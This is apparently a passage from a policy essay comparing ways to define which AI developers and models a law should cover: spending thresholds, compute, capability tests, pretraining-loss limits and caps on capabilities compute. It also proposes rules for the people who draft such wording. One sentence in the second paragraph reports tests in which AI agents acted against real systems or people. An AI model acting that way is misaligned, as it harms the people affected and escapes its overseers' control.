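Individual models are hard to regulate because a developer can train a dozen versions, combine them or release one under a new name. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Dean Ball, a policy writer who later worked in the Trump White House, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor at Yale, proposed regulating the company instead. The law would cover companies that spend a large amount on AI research and development, such as $1 billion a year, regardless of the size of any one model. They argued that many of the risks, such as the theft of research secrets and the use of unreleased systems inside the company, are tied to the business as a whole rather than to any single model.

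The Hugging Face attack of July 2026 is good evidence for their view. California's law missed it because coverage depended on how much compute went into the models involved. A threshold of $1 billion in annual research spending would clearly have covered OpenAI. Schwab and colleagues report that in the same month the UK's AI Security Institute and two developers each described other cases of AI agents acting against real systems or people during tests. The institute counted 19 such events in ten test runs. A rule that applied only to released products would have missed these too.

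Weil and colleagues nevertheless preferred compute to any developer-level threshold, because it is measurable, verifiable and more closely related to the risk. Bommasani and colleagues' objection to headcount applies to spending too, since the law would cover a rich company whose research goes into harmless AI, such as better photo editing. The $1 billion figure can also go out of date, because more unremarkable companies will pass it as AI budgets grow, and a dangerous model may cost much less as training gets cheaper.

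Companies can also influence what counts as research spending. Suppose a developer spends $1.1 billion and reclassifies $150 million of engineers' salaries as customer support. It now reports $950 million, and the law no longer covers it. California's revenue test includes the income of a developer's affiliates, which guards against moving sales to a sister company. A spending test would likewise need to include affiliates' spending and set accounting rules for what is research. Still, auditors know how to trace $150 million moved between accounts.

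A spending threshold might also lead AI companies to cut research, just as some banks slowed their lending to stay below a size limit. If a company approaching $1 billion in research spending cut safety research, the definition would have made things worse. Drafters could exclude safety work from the total, but they would then have to define it.

### Testing what a model can do

The most direct approach is to define a dangerous model by its abilities, such as being able to break into a well-defended computer network. Governments rarely do this. In the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, prohibitions concerned uses of a system nearly four times as often as its abilities, so officials generally have to wait until someone has done harm.

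Heim and Koessler accept that capability tracks risk better than compute. They favour compute as a first filter because it is available early and outsiders, such as the company renting out the computers, can check it. They also think it is hard to evade, since a developer that uses less compute will usually get a weaker and therefore safer model. Regulators would test the models the filter selects and base the heavier duties on the results. Weil and colleagues also recommend combining a compute filter with capability tests.

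The pairing works only if the filter lets dangerous models through to the tests, and the tests are getting less reliable. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, warned that measuring these abilities is becoming more difficult. A test on which every new model scores near the top can't show which of them is more dangerous. A developer can also get a low score without cheating, by making little effort to bring out what its model can do.

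Outside testers depend on the developer for access and for permission to publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic used its right to remove confidential information to take out most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed what was missing. Anthropic's stated reason, that the information "could accelerate other AI developers", is a good one. But if a law's scope depended on such an assessment, rivals and the public would have to accept that scope without seeing most of the evidence for it.

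### Pretraining loss, a yardstick from the companies it would limit

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist suggested a measure that is closer to capability than compute is but still produces a single number. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of one) in an enormous body of text, a stage called pretraining. They then test it on text it has not seen:

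loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that actually came next)

perplexity = e^loss

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, as though it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time. Better models have lower loss, so a limit would forbid developers to go *below* a certain loss.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) published OpenAI's own figures and argued that developers should use perplexity to compare models and set shared safety standards. A forum post, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), contains the central passage. Pachocki expected transformative new abilities at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.70. He proposed that developers commit to "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they reached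 a stated milestone in understanding and monitoring their models.

Davidmanheim noticed that loss per token depends on how a company cuts text into tokens. Suppose two companies' models predict the same file of code equally well, with a total loss of 8,000. If one company divides the file into 10,000 tokens and the other into 12,500, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.64. A rule that stops models with a loss below 0.68 would stop the second company but not the first. Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, so a simple per-token limit would have bound Anthropic sooner.

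OpenAI staff replied that they had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. It is easy, because one can divide the total by the number of characters instead. Davidmanheim thought that a company acting in good faith would not leave others to explain why its rule needed correcting. There is no evidence that OpenAI meant to disadvantage Anthropic, and it gave away useful information about itself by publishing. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked it for doing so to its own real disadvantage. But the episode shows how a technical choice that looks neutral can favour the firm whose engineers made it.

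On 4 December, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called the measure an excellent research tool but a flawed basis for a limit. The measure ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems, write code and behave well. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Anthropic worries that under such a limit developers would put more effort into that stage, which has its own safety problems, and would use the waiting time to find better training methods.

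OpenAI's history supports the objection. Its models GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on overall capability. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A limit set just below GPT-4's loss in 2023 would therefore have blocked GPT-4.5, a larger model with a lower loss, and allowed the much more useful GPT-5.2. The graph may not be exact, since OpenAI changed how it splits up text during the period and tested on a small amount of data. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains that the data were also computer code. The graph may therefore be a weaker guide to other abilities, such as a model's knowledge of biology.

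Heim and Koessler had made the same choice in 2024, advising regulators to count only the compute used in pretraining. At the time, training after pretraining typically used about 1% as much compute, though they knew it could improve a model as much as using five to twenty times more compute in pretraining would. Their advice was reasonable, but within two years scientists at the leading developers were arguing about the later training it left out.

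The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants AI development to slow down, found ways to cheat a limit on pre-training perplexity. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), Larsen, Lifland and Westover imagine a model that never uses the letter Z. It gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero, so its loss on normal text is infinite, and it satisfies any minimum loss while remaining extremely capable. That would be obvious, but a subtler version might go unnoticed. Suppose the minimum loss is 0.70 and a model's true loss is 0.66. Its developer could make the model give almost no probability to an unimportant token that accounts for one in 500 tokens. If each appearance of that token adds 25 to the total loss, the average rises by 0.05 to 0.71, and the model complies. The developer could probably undo the damage afterwards with a little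 extra training.

Larsen and colleagues want auditors to read the training code and data and use training to try to draw out the model's hidden abilities. Even then, some cases would be unclear, such as a company that trains its model to predict several tokens at once. A limit could also leave companies with a stock of unused improvements, which a thief could take or the companies could apply all at once when the limit ended. Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal, if a reasonable third party judges compliance, because it could establish a standard that others then improve. Pachocki had not specified who would judge compliance.

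### Sorting the computing

On 17 November, five days before Pachocki's article, Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposed limiting the share of its computing that a company spends on making its models more capable. In their illustration, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and most of the rest goes to serving customers. Anthropic had already suggested publishing a similar breakdown in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which listed compute allocation as one of three indicators, along with how much research AI does itself and how well people oversee AI agents.

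A limit like this depends entirely on the meaning of "capabilities" and does not restrict the models themselves. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, published the same day, tried to write a definition that companies could not escape by relabelling their work. They set three conditions: cutting the computing spent on these activities must slow progress, it must do so even if companies redescribe their work, and reasonable experts must mostly agree on how to classify a given project.

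They note that simply counting everything an AI company does as a capabilities activity would satisfy all three. They rejected this definition because they want companies to spend the computing they free up on safety, and because outside access to models spreads information and power more widely. So they allow exclusions but would rather count too much than too little, and they ignore activities that use little computing. If the definition proves hard to apply, they would first drop the exclusions for narrow safety work and narrow product development.

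Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety. An experiment that makes a model more honest and also better at programming would count against the company's allowance. This discourages evasion, but also some useful safety research. They admit they can't give a crisp definition, and they list misclassifying research as one of the main ways to cheat.

The proposed safeguard is an audit plus a random sample. Every two weeks or so, the company would publish its figures and describe perhaps 30 of its "non-capabilities" projects, drawn at random, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If a company hid forbidden research in a project that used 10% of the computing in that category, the chance that at least one of the 30 draws would pick it is 1 − 0.9^30, or about 96%. Splitting the research into ten smaller projects wouldn't lower that chance,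 because together they would still use 10%. But each piece might look more innocent, and an auditor would have to recognise the research from its description.

Dean and Larsen think stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies try to cheat. If that means 6% of all computing, a company limited to 20% could be using 26%, nearly a third more than allowed. That would still be far below 66%, so the limit would work despite an imprecise definition. Imprecision matters more for a compute threshold, because a model just below it escapes the duties altogether.

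### How the devices compare

The table rates each device on the four tests from the Institute for Law & AI. The ratings are judgements based on the cases above and assume competent drafting.

| Device | Tracks the risk | Resists circumvention | Clear | Flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clause against evasion | As well as the definition it protects | Only where someone can prove intent | No | Yes |
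| Close relatives of a listed item | Fairly well | Fairly well | No, unless the law describes the structure | Yes |
| Everything except listed exceptions | Poorly | Very well | Mostly | Yes for new products, no for new exceptions |
| Authority can add members or move the line | Well, if used | Well, if used | Partly | Yes, if used |
| Company's research spending | Fairly well | Fairly well, with audits | Yes | Partly |
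| Training compute | Less well each year | Fairly well | Yes | No |
| Pretraining loss | Partly | Poorly without auditors | Yes, once everyone uses one method | Partly |
| Capability tests | Best | Depends on who runs the tests | No | Yes |
| Share of computing spent on capabilities | Well | Fairly well, with audits | Partly | Yes |

Weak markers of risk matter less when the duties are light. A law that only requires registration could cover every developer above a modest spending threshold and let an agency exempt the harmless ones. Weil and colleagues suggest exemptions for models that have fallen out of use or that have run for months without adding to a particular risk, which would cover the outdated models above the EU's threshold. A power to stop a release needs a clearer boundary because a mistake could cost a company billions of dollars, so a capability test run by an independent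 tester seems worth the effort there. Separate definitions for separate duties also leave a company with less to gain from evading any one of them.

### Rules for the people who write the wording

None of these devices helps if a company has quietly written the exception it needs. Some governments already require officials to disclose who influenced a text. Since late 2023, a member of the European Parliament who steers a bill has had to attach a list of the people and organisations that gave input. A 1993 American executive order required agencies to identify the changes they made to a major regulation at the request of the White House's regulatory office.

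The European list names the contributors but not the sentences they supplied. For definitions, a more useful record would show each change of wording, who asked for it, and which products it brought under the rule or excluded. With such a record, members of Congress would have learned about Citigroup's 70 lines before a newspaper reported them. Keeping it would take staff time, and lobbyists could avoid it by phoning or by sending suggestions through a friendly professor. But a legislator who copies a paragraph knows who sent it, so requiring legislators to record the source would add little work.

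Conflict-of-interest rules are harder to get right. American law generally bars federal officials, including outside experts on advisory committees, from matters that affect their own finances. An agency can waive the bar for a committee member if its need for the person's knowledge outweighs the potential conflict. Agencies writing AI rules would often need such waivers. A co-leader of California's working group has since joined Anthropic, and some of the best-informed people on both sides of the dispute over PFAS had paid work that touched on it. A strict ban would leave the drafting to people who don't know how to count training compute. If the agency must publish each waiver with its reasons, critics can at least check the expert's advice more closely.

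The remaining approach is to fund groups that can challenge large companies. The EU helps to fund European organisations that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment in technical standards work, although they have no vote. Under a more unusual scheme in California, a consumer group that takes part in a case before the state's Public Utilities Commission can recover its lawyers' and experts' fees if it made a "substantial contribution" to the decision, and the utilities' customers ultimately pay. This lets a group hire an engineer to examine a utility's figures as closely as the utility does, but the group must cover the fees first and may wait a long time for repayment, which favours established organisations.

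A similar fund for AI rules would need to pay people to examine proposed definitions as well as to attend meetings. One knowledgeable person explained the dispute over tokens in a short post on the day OpenAI published its proposal, but in a standards committee or a comment period, someone would have to be paid to do that work.
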